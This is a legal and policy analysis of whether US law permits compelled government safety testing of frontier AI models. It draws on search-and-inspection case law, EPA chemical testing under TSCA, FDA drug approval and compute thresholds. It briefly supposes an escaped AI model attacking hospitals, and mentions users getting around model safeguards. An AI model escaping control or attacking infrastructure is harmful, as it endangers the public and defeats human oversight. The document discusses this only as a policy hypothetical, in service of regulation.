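San Francisco prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let a housing inspector without a warrant into his home, which was in a part of a building not approved for residential use. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant once Camara had objected, but that the city could get one without evidence that anything was wrong with his home. The city could rely on reasonable standards for inspecting an area, such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. An emergency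 could justify entering without a warrant. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the warrant requirement to businesses.

The Court therefore allowed inspections based on a building's category, without suspicion of the particular building. A judge still has to confirm that the category is reasonable and that the building falls within it. The inspector can't pick a home out of dislike for the tenant, and the tenant can check the warrant to see what the inspector may look at.

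Eleven years later, the government argued that workplace safety inspectors should not need warrants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an inspector had tried to search the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm, though no one had complained about it. The government said that requiring a warrant would give employers time to hide hazards. The Court replied that most businesses would let inspectors in voluntarily, and that officials could get a warrant without notifying a business that might refuse. It objected most to the inspectors' freedom to decide whom to search and when. A warrant based on a general inspection plan with neutral criteria would limit that freedom, and officials would not need any suspicion about the firm to get one.

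### Industries that can be inspected without a warrant

The Court has made an exception for "closely regulated" industries. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* lists the only four the Court has recognised: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running an automobile junkyard. The theory is that people who enter such a business know that inspectors will come, and so can expect less privacy.

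*New York v. Burger* (1987) was the junkyard case. Police officers asked to see the owner's licence and his list of vehicles, and he had neither. They then checked the identification numbers on his stock and found stolen cars and parts. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulations.
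2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulations work.
3. The law must replace the protection of a warrant by making inspections regular and predictable, defining what inspectors may examine, and limiting their discretion.

New York met the second condition because stolen parts pass quickly through a junkyard, so officers who gave advance notice of an inspection would find nothing. It met the third by telling owners that their businesses would be inspected, and by limiting inspections to business hours and to records and vehicles.

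In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to add hotels to the list of closely regulated industries. A city ordinance let any police officer demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, and an owner who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court held that the owner must first have a chance at precompliance review, in which a neutral decision maker considers the demand before the owner can be punished for refusing it. An administrative law judge could conduct the review, and it would be needed only when an owner objected. Officers who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime.

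Precompliance review gives a company more protection than the European system, in which a developer must persuade a court to suspend an access request. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have a problem if the daily fines began while a developer was still waiting for a judge to hear its objections. Congress could fix this with one sentence that delays the fines until the review is over.

### A dog kennel and a lobster boat

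Lower courts disagree about which other industries are closely regulated. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) reports that they have added pharmacies, day care centres, commercial fisheries and jewellers. They also disagree about whether an industry has to be dangerous to qualify. Judge Harris Hartz wrote in the Tenth Circuit case *Johnson v. Smith* (2024) that three federal appeals courts treat danger as one factor among several, while a fourth seems to require it.

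Scott Johnson trained bird dogs at his home in Kansas, where state law allowed inspectors to visit kennels without a warrant or prior notice. A trial judge dismissed his challenge to the law, but the appeals court revived it because the state had not yet shown that training kennels were closely regulated or that surprise visits were necessary. The court considered the history of inspections in the industry, the extent of its regulation, the practice of other states and the danger to the public. Kansas had been able to inspect kennels like Johnson's for 33 years, which the court did not find very long. Only nine states allowed unannounced inspections of such kennels without a warrant, other than for a first licence or after a complaint.

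Hartz also refused to count the inspection rule itself as evidence of close regulation. If it counted, a legislature could remove a business's protection against searches just by authorising them. He wanted evidence from practice that warrants would not work before accepting that warrantless inspections were necessary. He doubted that a kennel could hide serious neglect in the time it takes to get a warrant, since a mistreated dog would not recover that quickly.

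In November 2025, the First Circuit upheld much more intrusive monitoring of lobster boats. Maine requires fishermen with federal lobster permits to carry a tracker that records their position every minute at sea, even on private trips. Frank Thompson, a fisherman, argued that this was an unreasonable search and would expose his best fishing grounds. The court held that it was a reasonable search of a closely regulated industry, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). Two years earlier, the Fifth Circuit had struck down a similar tracking rule for charter fishing boats, treating charter fishing as a separate industry from commercial fishing.

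Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take his case. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the Court had never settled on a test. The Court had relied mainly on history in the liquor case, on public safety for firearms and on the amount of regulation for junkyards. The foundation supported Thompson, but its description of the cases is accurate. The Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. A refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling below, so the law remains unsettled.

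### Is a model test a search?

Officials don't need legal power to test a public chatbot, because they can open an account and question it like any other customer. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop open to the public had not searched it. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, but breaking those terms probably would not make ordinary use a search.

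If an agency demands a copy of the weights and runs the model itself, the demand looks like a subpoena for records, because weights are stored data. But running the model could be a separate search. No court has decided whether running a lawfully obtained model is a search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated both the collection of railway workers' urine and its laboratory analysis as searches. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), it held that a field test on a powder was not a search, because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. *Skinner* is the closer case because weeks of experiments on a model reveal much more than a single yes-or-no fact, although a company can't claim the same privacy as a worker giving a urine sample.

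Testers may instead send queries to a restricted model on the developer's own servers. Nobody enters the building, and the agency gets answers that did not exist before it asked. A judge might compare this to the reports required in *Morton Salt* or treat it as a search of a private computer system, but no court has decided the question. The law is clearer for white-box testing on the company's premises. Officials who enter without consent to examine the model are conducting an inspection, for which *Barlow's* would normally require a warrant.

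The choice between a subpoena and a warrant affects the procedure more than the evidence the agency needs. A developer can refuse a subpoena and make the agency go to court, whereas an agency with a warrant has already persuaded a judge and can start at once. With either one, the agency could probably test a model without evidence that it is dangerous. A published plan to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release, and again after each major change, would closely resemble the standards the Court approved in *Camara*.

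The plan would still have to limit officials' discretion. If a department could test one company's model five times and never test a rival's, the department's power would resemble the power the Court rejected in *Barlow's*. A good plan would list the dangers that testers may look for and the access each test normally requires. It could also allow extra tests after an incident, since judges have long accepted a specific complaint as a reason to inspect.

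### Would AI development count as closely regulated?

AI development probably does not at present count as a "closely regulated" industry, the kind that officials may sometimes inspect without a warrant. The industry has no history of such inspections, and federal law imposes few rules specifically on AI developers. California's rules require disclosure, which is far less intrusive than letting officials enter a developer's premises. The European Commission's testing powers show that another government considers close supervision necessary, but an American judge would probably give more weight to the practice of other US states.

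The government's best argument is that AI models can be dangerous. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court said it would be absurd if a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could escape inspection because it had no long history of regulation. The government could say the same about models that help people attack networks or make weapons. But the nuclear industry also had a comprehensive licensing system. Under Hartz's reasoning, Congress could not make AI development closely regulated just by passing a law that allows surprise tests. It would probably need broader rules on matters such as security, record-keeping and the handling of dangerous models.

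Congress would also have to define the industry narrowly. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter boats as part of the general fishing industry, and a court could likewise object to grouping a company that makes a spelling checker with one that trains the largest models. A compute threshold would help by separating developers whose models could plausibly cause severe harm from thousands of other software firms.

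Even then, the government would have to explain why it couldn't get a warrant. Junkyard owners can move stolen parts in an hour, but a thorough model test takes weeks and usually needs the developer's help, so surprise matters much less. A dishonest developer might still swap in a weaker model or delete its logs. To guard against this, an agency could get a warrant without notifying the developer first, or order the company to preserve the model while a judge considers its objections. The exception for closely regulated industries would therefore save the government little time in routine testing, and relying on it would make a lawsuit more likely.

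Officials could rely on the emergency exception if an escaped model were attacking hospitals and they needed access to its developer's systems to stop it. The exception would cover only what was needed to deal with the attack, so it would not justify a month of research into the model's knowledge of pathogens.

### Making the test a condition of release

Congress could also let a developer refuse the test but bar it from releasing the model if it does. The American AI Security Act comes close to this. Companies already accept similar conditions in other industries. A drug maker must submit test results before it can sell a new medicine, and in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court stressed that a firearms dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that inspections come with it.

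The law limits what the government can demand in return for a licence. Kansas law treated anyone who accepted a kennel licence as having agreed to inspections, and Johnson argued that the state could not make him give up his constitutional rights in order to train dogs. The appeals court revived that claim along with his main one. Requiring a test before a model's release would be easier to defend if the test measured the danger that release would create, and harder if the developer also had to hand over data unrelated to safety or let officials search its offices at any time.

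This approach is weaker when a company keeps a model for its own use, because the government has no sales licence to withhold. Congress could also require a licence for training or internal use, but a court would be more likely to see that as a direct order to submit to a test.

### Free speech objections

A developer could argue that a compelled test violates the First Amendment by forcing its model to produce answers the company would never publish. The developer would first have to show that those answers are its speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. No appeals court has settled the question. Even if some output is protected, testers who record whether a model can write working attack code are not making the company express an opinion or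 telling the public that it holds one.

The First Amendment argument is stronger against laws that make companies assess their own risks in writing. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges thought the rule forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A government test of hacking ability avoids much of this problem because the government writes the assessment. Compelled testing may therefore be easier to defend than some forms of compelled disclosure, although it is more intrusive in other ways.

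Delaying a release also raises a free-speech objection. If publishing a model is a form of speech, a law that forbids publication until officials finish their tests resembles the licensing of books or films. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and gave film-makers a right to a prompt court ruling. An open-ended test would therefore be hard to defend, but a 30-day limit on testing would help the government's case. A company that sells access to a model for writing software has a weaker claim than a film-maker, however, and no court has said whether model weights count as speech.

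Developers may find the Supreme Court's decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) more useful. First Choice is a religious charity in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state's attorney general had received no public complaints about it, but he demanded 28 categories of documents, including some that would reveal the names and employers of many of its donors. The charity sued in federal court before any state judge had ordered it to comply. The lower courts thought it had sued too early.

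The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the demand was already harming the charity by discouraging donations, even though only a state court could enforce it. A promise to keep the names confidential did not remove the harm. The Court ruled that the charity could ask a federal court to decide whether the subpoena was lawful, but did not decide that question itself.

The law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) describes the ruling as a potentially powerful tool for anyone who receives a government demand that burdens speech, association or other federal rights. That is plausible if a state attorney general asks an AI company for the names of users who discussed abortion or criticised the governor. It is hard to support if the attorney general asks for access to test whether a model can break into networks, because the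 Court relied on the harm of exposing a group's supporters. The charity also sued under a statute that covers state officials, so a developer facing a federal agency would need another legal basis for suing.

A company could also claim that a test was punishment for its opinions. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand for documents from a media watchdog, which had probably been targeted for its reporting on the social network X. A developer could make a similar case if it had publicly criticised the president and was then the only one to receive a demand for its model weights. The government's best defence would be to give every comparable developer the same test on a neutral schedule.

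### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides in order to register them for sale. The agency could disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications, and Monsanto sued to stop this.

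The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material the company had marked as a trade secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose companies' data, so Monsanto could not object to terms it had accepted in return for the right to sell pesticides. The Court also refused to block the programme, because a company whose property had been taken could sue for compensation.

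This suggests that Congress can require AI developers to reveal secrets to government testers if it states the terms in advance and the tests relate to the model's dangers. A developer might reply that selling software is an ordinary business, not a favour from the government. The Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). But it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards, and the government would describe a model that can help make a weapon as a hazardous product. Whether a judge agreed might depend on how well the government could support that description.

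Testing on the company's premises could lead to another property claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter the farms. It added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, particularly when they are a condition of a permit and bear on the risk involved. White-box tests for dangerous capabilities should qualify as such inspections if the testers do only what the tests require. No court has applied either case to an AI model.

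Monsanto objected to the disclosure and use of its data. For an AI model, it would likewise matter whether the agency only tested the model or also disclosed or used it. Testers can learn that a model writes working attack code without giving anyone else its weights. If the agency gave those weights to a rival or used the model for its own purposes, the developer would have a much stronger claim, especially if the law had promised confidentiality, and the compensation could run to billions of dollars.

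Theft is harder to deal with because courts are reluctant to treat an accident or a criminal's act as a taking by the government. If hackers stole the weights from a government laboratory, the developer would lose its secret just as completely, but it might have to prove negligence instead of a taking, and Congress limits when the United States can be sued for negligence. A testing law could avoid the dispute by keeping the weights on the developer's servers wherever possible and specifying who pays if officials insist on taking a copy.

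## What happened when a regulator had to show risk before ordering safety tests?

For 40 years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to make findings about a chemical's risk, or about how widely people used it, before ordering companies to test it. By 2005, the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Judges required little evidence of danger, but gathering that evidence and turning it into a rule took years for each chemical. Congress created a faster way to order tests in 2016, but the first court to review an order issued that way struck it down.

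The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals but not drugs, food or pesticides. An important difference from government testing is that companies run the tests themselves and send EPA the results. Even so, the law provides decades of evidence about what happens when a regulator needs information about a particular product before it can demand more.

### The original threshold

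Under section 4 of the 1976 Act, EPA had to find that existing data on a chemical were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and it reached people or the environment on a large scale.

A finding of possible risk is specific to each case. The production finding is closer to a category trigger, but the Act gave no figure for "substantial", so manufacturers could dispute EPA's estimates for each chemical. They did this with cumene, an industrial chemical, arguing that EPA had exaggerated how much of it escaped into the air. According to ELR's case summary, *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), a federal appeals court accepted that estimate but found fault with EPA's claim about releases into water. The court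 generally upheld the rule.

To ban or restrict a chemical, EPA had to find that it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. Congress deliberately set a lower standard for testing, using the word "may" to try to avoid a circular requirement. A House committee explained in 1976 that making EPA prove the risk first would defeat the purpose of testing, because an agency with that proof should already be regulating the chemical.

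### How much suspicion was enough

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided what "may" required in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). EPA wanted tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, which factories used in making metal soaps and other industrial products. Manufacturing consumed all of the acid, so no finished product contained any, but EPA was worried about roughly 400 workers who might get it on their skin.

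EPA ordered animal studies of daily doses for 90 days, doses during pregnancy, and how the body absorbs and processes the chemical. The manufacturers argued that the agency first had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

Chief Judge Patricia Wald, writing for the court, accepted EPA's lower standard. The agency needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough at that level of exposure to present an unreasonable risk. A hunch was not enough, but Wald quoted another appeals court's view that EPA only had to demonstrate "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

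EPA's evidence of toxicity was incomplete. EPA admitted that one of its main studies was not good enough for assessing the risk to humans. In one experiment, 71.1 percent of the exposed group showed foetal harm, compared with 4.4 percent of the unexposed group. But the animal studies used doses 10 to 30 times higher than a worker was likely to receive. EPA pointed out that the chemical resembled valproic acid, which was known to harm embryos. Wald thought this evidence was enough. If EPA had needed studies at realistic doses, it would have had to pay for them itself or wait for someone else to publish them, and Congress had wanted the industry to pay.

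EPA had not documented any case of a worker touching the chemical. It inferred that some did, because companies handled 20 to 25 million pounds a year at about 100 plants, where safety practices could vary, and no federal rule required gloves. The industry commissioned a survey to show that workers wore them anyway. But a quarter of the companies that replied reported occasional skin contact, and 8 percent did not tell their workers to wear gloves. Wald held that EPA could rely on inferences unless the industry's evidence reduced them to speculation. She also held that rare contact could justify a test if a single dose might be harmful.

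An AI authority could probably meet a similar standard for most frontier models. It could point to dangerous abilities in the developer's previous model, much as EPA pointed to valproic acid, and infer the chance of misuse from the number of users and past cases of people getting around the safeguards. It could also rely on the ruling on rare exposure, since one successful attack might do enormous damage. The standard would be harder to meet for a model built in an unfamiliar way or by an unknown company.

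Less encouragingly, the process took about four years. A committee of government scientists recommended the chemical for priority testing in May 1984, EPA issued its final rule in November 1986, and the last results arrived in June 1988. The court had refused to suspend the rule during the lawsuit, so the companies finished the tests four months before Wald confirmed that EPA could order them. Four years may be tolerable for a chemical, whose properties stay the same, but a developer would probably have replaced an AI model several times by then.

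### Why EPA tested so few chemicals

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that, besides ordering few tests, EPA had internally reviewed only about 2 percent of the chemicals on its original list. In 1998 EPA looked for public data on 2,863 of the most common chemicals, those that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found all six basic types of safety data for 7 percent of them and none for 43 percent.

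In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2009) gave a House subcommittee GAO's explanation. EPA officials had told GAO that a test rule took two to ten years to complete. Issuing one could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a 1994 estimate. EPA also had to gather the evidence for its findings. If companies didn't volunteer their existing data, EPA had to issue one rule to obtain it and then another to require new tests. Industry representatives thought these powers were adequate, but EPA officials considered the two steps slow and wasteful. In practice, EPA often faced something like an exhaustion requirement, even though the Act did not contain one.

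The Act also gave companies a reason not to investigate their own products. A company had to tell EPA immediately if it learned that its chemical presented a substantial risk, but it generally had no duty to test. Testing could therefore give EPA grounds to demand more tests or restrict the chemical. Only about 15 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data, though cost was probably the main reason. If an AI law required evidence about a particular model before the government could order tests, developers might similarly test less thoroughly unless the law separately required them to test well.

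GAO's figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of requiring EPA to show risk first. EPA obtained tests of about 60 chemicals through consent agreements, negotiated contracts that it believed it could enforce. It formally decided not to require tests for another 250, in a number of cases because companies or others had supplied the data after EPA started the process. Many of the 62,000 chemicals may not have needed new tests at all. GAO also relied heavily on EPA officials, who had an interest in blaming the law for delays that the agency's budget and priorities might have partly caused.

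The threshold itself does not seem to have been too high, given how weak the evidence was in the 1988 case. The greater problem was that EPA had to document its suspicions for one chemical at a time and then complete a full rulemaking. Consent agreements avoided both steps, and testing under them usually began in less than a year, but they worked only when the companies were willing.

A voluntary programme that began in 1998 used a simple production threshold and brought in far more chemicals in seven years than individual findings had in 26. EPA asked companies for basic data on about 2,800 chemicals produced in large volumes, and by 2005 only about 300 of those it had originally identified lacked commitments. The comparison with test rules is imperfect, since companies could submit old studies or computer predictions instead of new tests.

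GAO drew a similar conclusion and recommended that Congress let EPA require testing once a chemical reached a substantial production volume, as long as the tests were necessary. That would have been a category trigger much like the compute thresholds for AI models. The European Union adopted such a system in 2006 through a law called REACH. Companies must supply safety information on chemicals they produce above specified volumes, and regulators can ask for more.

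### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress didn't go that far when it reformed the Act in 2016. EPA must now sort chemicals into high and low priority and evaluate the risks of each high-priority chemical within three years, with one possible six-month extension. If it needs new information for an evaluation, it can order companies to produce it without first warning them or finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. The old route remains available, and ELR's *Toxic Substances Control Act*, a summary of the statute, explains that EPA can now use orders and consent agreements there as well.

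At an earlier stage, EPA still decides whether a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, and gives it high priority if so. It no longer has to establish this again for every test, but it does have to show that it needs the information. In a "statement of need," EPA must explain what is missing, how it used the information it already had, why any tests on vertebrate animals are justified, and why it chose an order over a rule or a consent agreement.

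*Title 15 Commerce and Trade* also requires EPA to test in tiers. The agency starts with simple screening tests or a review of existing information, then uses the results to decide whether further tests are necessary. It can skip this stage if the information it has justifies more advanced testing. It must also consider what the tests would cost and whether laboratories have the capacity to run them.

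Congress was wary of letting one of EPA's testing powers become a general demand for data. The Act, in the copy on omb.report, bars EPA from using that power to set minimum information requirements for chemicals more broadly. American law therefore still relies mostly on EPA choosing individual chemicals to test, whereas REACH's requirements apply to whole classes.

### The quail test

In December 2019, EPA gave high priority to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that companies use to make other chemicals. In March 2022, it ordered companies to test whether long-term exposure harmed reproduction in earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would feed the chemical to northern bobwhite quail. Government monitoring had found the chemical in soil and water, and researchers had once injected it into chicken eggs, but EPA had no data on its long-term effects on birds. EPA internally estimated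 the cost at $288,283.

The Vinyl Institute, a trade group acting for seven companies, challenged the quail test in court. The case produced the first judicial opinion on the power to order tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024). In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Judge Karen Henderson agreed that EPA needed the information. But the court vacated (cancelled) the order and sent the matter back to the agency because EPA had not published enough of the reasoning that the Act required.

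| What EPA had to justify | What the public record lacked | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its use of existing information | The details of a bird study on a related chemical and of long-term studies on mammals, and the reason mammal results could not stand in for birds | Inadequate |
| Testing on vertebrates | Which computer models and other alternatives EPA had considered, and why they would not work | Inadequate |
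| Tiered testing | The same explanations, because EPA relied on its review of existing information | Inadequate |
| Choosing an order | Nothing, since EPA had said that an order would be faster | Upheld |
| Testing without proof that birds encounter toxic amounts | Nothing, since the new power does not require this proof | Upheld |
| Cost and laboratory capacity | The cost estimate, and any sign that EPA had considered whether laboratories and staff were available | Inadequate |

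EPA had most of the missing explanations in its files. Its spreadsheets listed several computer models it had considered, and its lawyers told the court that one predicted effects on aquatic species and another dealt with cancer in humans. An EPA official told the judges that toxicologists do not apply results from mammals to birds because the animals' bodies differ too much. But EPA gave the Vinyl Institute its internal records only after the lawsuit began. Henderson held that EPA could not defend the order with material it had kept from the public when it issued it.

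EPA's problem was more poor documentation than a weak case for the test. A few more pages in the original order might have saved most of it, although EPA had no record of checking whether laboratories were available. The case shows that requiring a regulator to demonstrate need can cause long delays, but not that a regulator can't meet the requirement. The court ruled more than two years after EPA issued the order, and a year after the deadline for the entire risk evaluation.

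Part of the trouble was that Congress told judges to review these orders more closely than most agency decisions. An AI law could require the authority to explain why it needs a test but tell the courts to decide quickly, or to intervene only if the explanation is unreasonable.

Applied to AI, Henderson's rule about secret evidence would stop officials from demanding a model and putting together their reasons only after the developer sued. However, an authority may have good grounds that it cannot safely publish, such as classified intelligence or a method for bypassing a model's safeguards. A statute could deal with this by letting the judge and the developer's lawyers see the evidence in confidence.

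An AI law could easily copy one feature of the order. Companies could avoid new tests by sending EPA existing studies within 30 days, and they could ask for more time. EPA had dropped a test of another chemical, triphenyl phosphate, after a company sent it a suitable study. An AI developer could similarly submit the results of a recent outside evaluation, and the authority could cancel the test or limit it to the remaining questions.

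### When the applicant must supply the data

A drug company has to test a new medicine whether or not anyone suspects it is dangerous. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the process in the United States. The company tests the drug on animals and then runs trials in people, starting with basic toxicity before moving on to safety and effectiveness in patients. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company can sell the drug.

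Similarly, pesticide makers must submit safety data before EPA will register a product, and for many outdoor pesticides the data must include a study of bird reproduction. EPA can routinely get this kind of test from pesticide makers because they need its permission to sell their products. It failed to get the same kind of test for an industrial solvent that was already on the market.

Carpenter and Ezell call this combination of compulsory testing and a power to refuse permission "approval regulation". The two parts support each other, because a company that needs permission will run the tests the regulator wants. A company with more products on the way will also try to keep the regulator's trust. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, by contrast, delay usually favoured the company, because an existing chemical stayed on sale while EPA worked on its rule.

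EPA had a little of this bargaining power over new chemicals, since it could restrict them until it had enough data. By 2005, companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 notices for new chemicals, in some cases after EPA said it planned to require tests or impose other controls. An EPA official told GAO that companies may have doubted they would earn back the cost of testing. Some of the abandoned chemicals were probably harmless and might have been useful, which is a disadvantage of putting the burden on the applicant.

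The FDA's testing powers become narrower once a drug is on sale. Under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, it can require a further study only to assess a known serious risk, to assess signs of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when existing data suggest there could be one. If the FDA approved the drug without requiring the study, it must also have new safety information. It cannot require a study if reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health data would be enough, and it cannot require a clinical trial if a less demanding study would be enough.

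Drug law therefore requires tests for a whole category of drugs before sale. After sale, the FDA must justify each further test for the specific drug and first rule out other ways of getting the information. This is reasonable because the FDA already has the results of the earlier trials, and doctors and patients keep reporting problems. Applying only the after-sale rule to AI models would make much less sense, because the regulator would have no earlier trials to draw on.

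Companies also have less reason to hurry with tests once they can sell the product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further research. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted another eight for review. These figures cover only one year's drugs, but they suggest that an AI authority should not rely on a company's promise to test a model after release.

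### Would approval regulation suit AI models?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval system would work for frontier AI yet. They say approval regulation depends on regulators being able to identify the product, measure its risks and see what companies are doing.

Results from thousands of patients taking a drug all concern the same molecule, but an AI model is easier to change. Its developer or a customer can retrain it on new data or connect it to other software, and either change may give it new abilities. The American AI Security Act would require another review after a "substantial" modification, but somebody would still have to decide which modifications are substantial.

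The risks of AI are also harder to measure than those of drugs. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and large trials let them estimate how often it happens. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophes. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this weakness to that of the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

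Finally, drug development is difficult to hide. Companies register their experimental drugs, hospitals take part in the trials, and insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. AI companies can build a model with far fewer outsiders knowing about it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect large training runs through the data centres that host them. The EU now requires developers to report their largest models. This solves part of the problem, but it relies on developers being honest and would not reveal every later modification.

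These objections weaken the case for requiring approval more than the case for requiring tests. To approve a model, an authority must judge whether its overall risk is acceptable, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. Finding out whether the model can break into a simulated network takes only the model, a good test and enough time. The difficulty of measuring AI risk is a reason to gather more evidence, even if it makes banning the model harder to defend.

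The same difficulty is also a reason not to require a showing of risk. An authority that can't estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe will struggle to show that the risk may be "unreasonable", especially if a court reviews its reasoning closely.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. When federal drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could not block medicines before sale, and the law and the science of drug trials developed over many decades. Lighter rules for AI could help regulators learn in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious accident could be catastrophic.

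### How closely do models resemble chemicals?

The small number of leading AI companies might make a showing requirement less of a burden for AI than it was for industrial chemicals. EPA was responsible for tens of thousands of chemicals, while the European Commission sent its safety questions to only about 10 companies with the most advanced models. An authority with a few dozen good specialists could write a careful justification for testing each of those companies' main models, which EPA could never have done for every chemical on its list.

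Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for chemicals. Even an efficient version of EPA's process would take too long if it required a public consultation and a lawsuit before each test. A good 1988 study of 2-ethylhexanoic acid is still valid because the substance hasn't changed, but a test of one AI model may be of little use in judging its successor. If the law required a new showing of risk for each version, the authority could spend most of its time justifying tests of models that were about to be replaced.

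Chemical companies also gave up less when EPA ordered a test than AI companies might. They chose the laboratory and kept control of their manufacturing secrets, so their main burden was paying for the test. An outside tester who examines a model's weights could learn things worth far more than the $288,283 that the quail test would have cost. EPA's experience is therefore stronger evidence against making regulators show danger before simple queries than before white-box access.

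Tiered testing would transfer well to AI. An authority could start with the developer's own results and a round of queries, which need little justification if they are required of every developer in the class. If it then wanted access to the weights, it could explain what it still needed to learn after the queries. By then it would have some evidence about the model, which EPA often lacked when it had to justify its first test of a chemical.

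## When is a preliminary showing worth what it costs?

Requiring a preliminary showing saves the cost of testing harmless models, but some dangerous models then go untested. The requirement is worthwhile when tests are expensive, few models are dangerous, and the authority can recognise most of the dangerous ones without a test. The authority usually can't do this for the largest AI models, because the evidence available before a test is either crude, held by the developer, or the result of harm that has already happened.

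### How well training compute picks out dangerous models

The main advantage of training compute is that it can be estimated before a model is trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But developers often learn this only after training a model, or even releasing it, whereas they have to plan the computation in advance. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that governments can track the chips and energy that a large training run needs. Performance has also risen fairly predictably with scale, so officials could roughly forecast what a new model would be able to do.

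A numerical threshold is also hard to dispute. Chemical companies could argue over whether they made a "substantial" quantity of something, but an AI developer knows roughly how many operations it used in training. The burden falls on companies that can afford it, since Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year.

But a large model isn't necessarily dangerous. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the EU's threshold. Yet in spring 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, the best models available could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). At least for network attacks, the EU's threshold covered models well before they were dangerous.

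A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe several ways to get a more capable model without using more training compute. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a model that would take 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch might need only 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

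Computation used when someone runs the model is a bigger problem. A "reasoning" model can often give a better answer by working on a question for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation to answer can make up for using about 100 times less in training. The law could hardly add this computation to the training total, because it happens after training and the customer decides how much to pay for.

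Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, is easier to deal with because it is still training, so a law that counts all training computation can include it. Brundage and colleagues say reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text that early compute rules were designed for.

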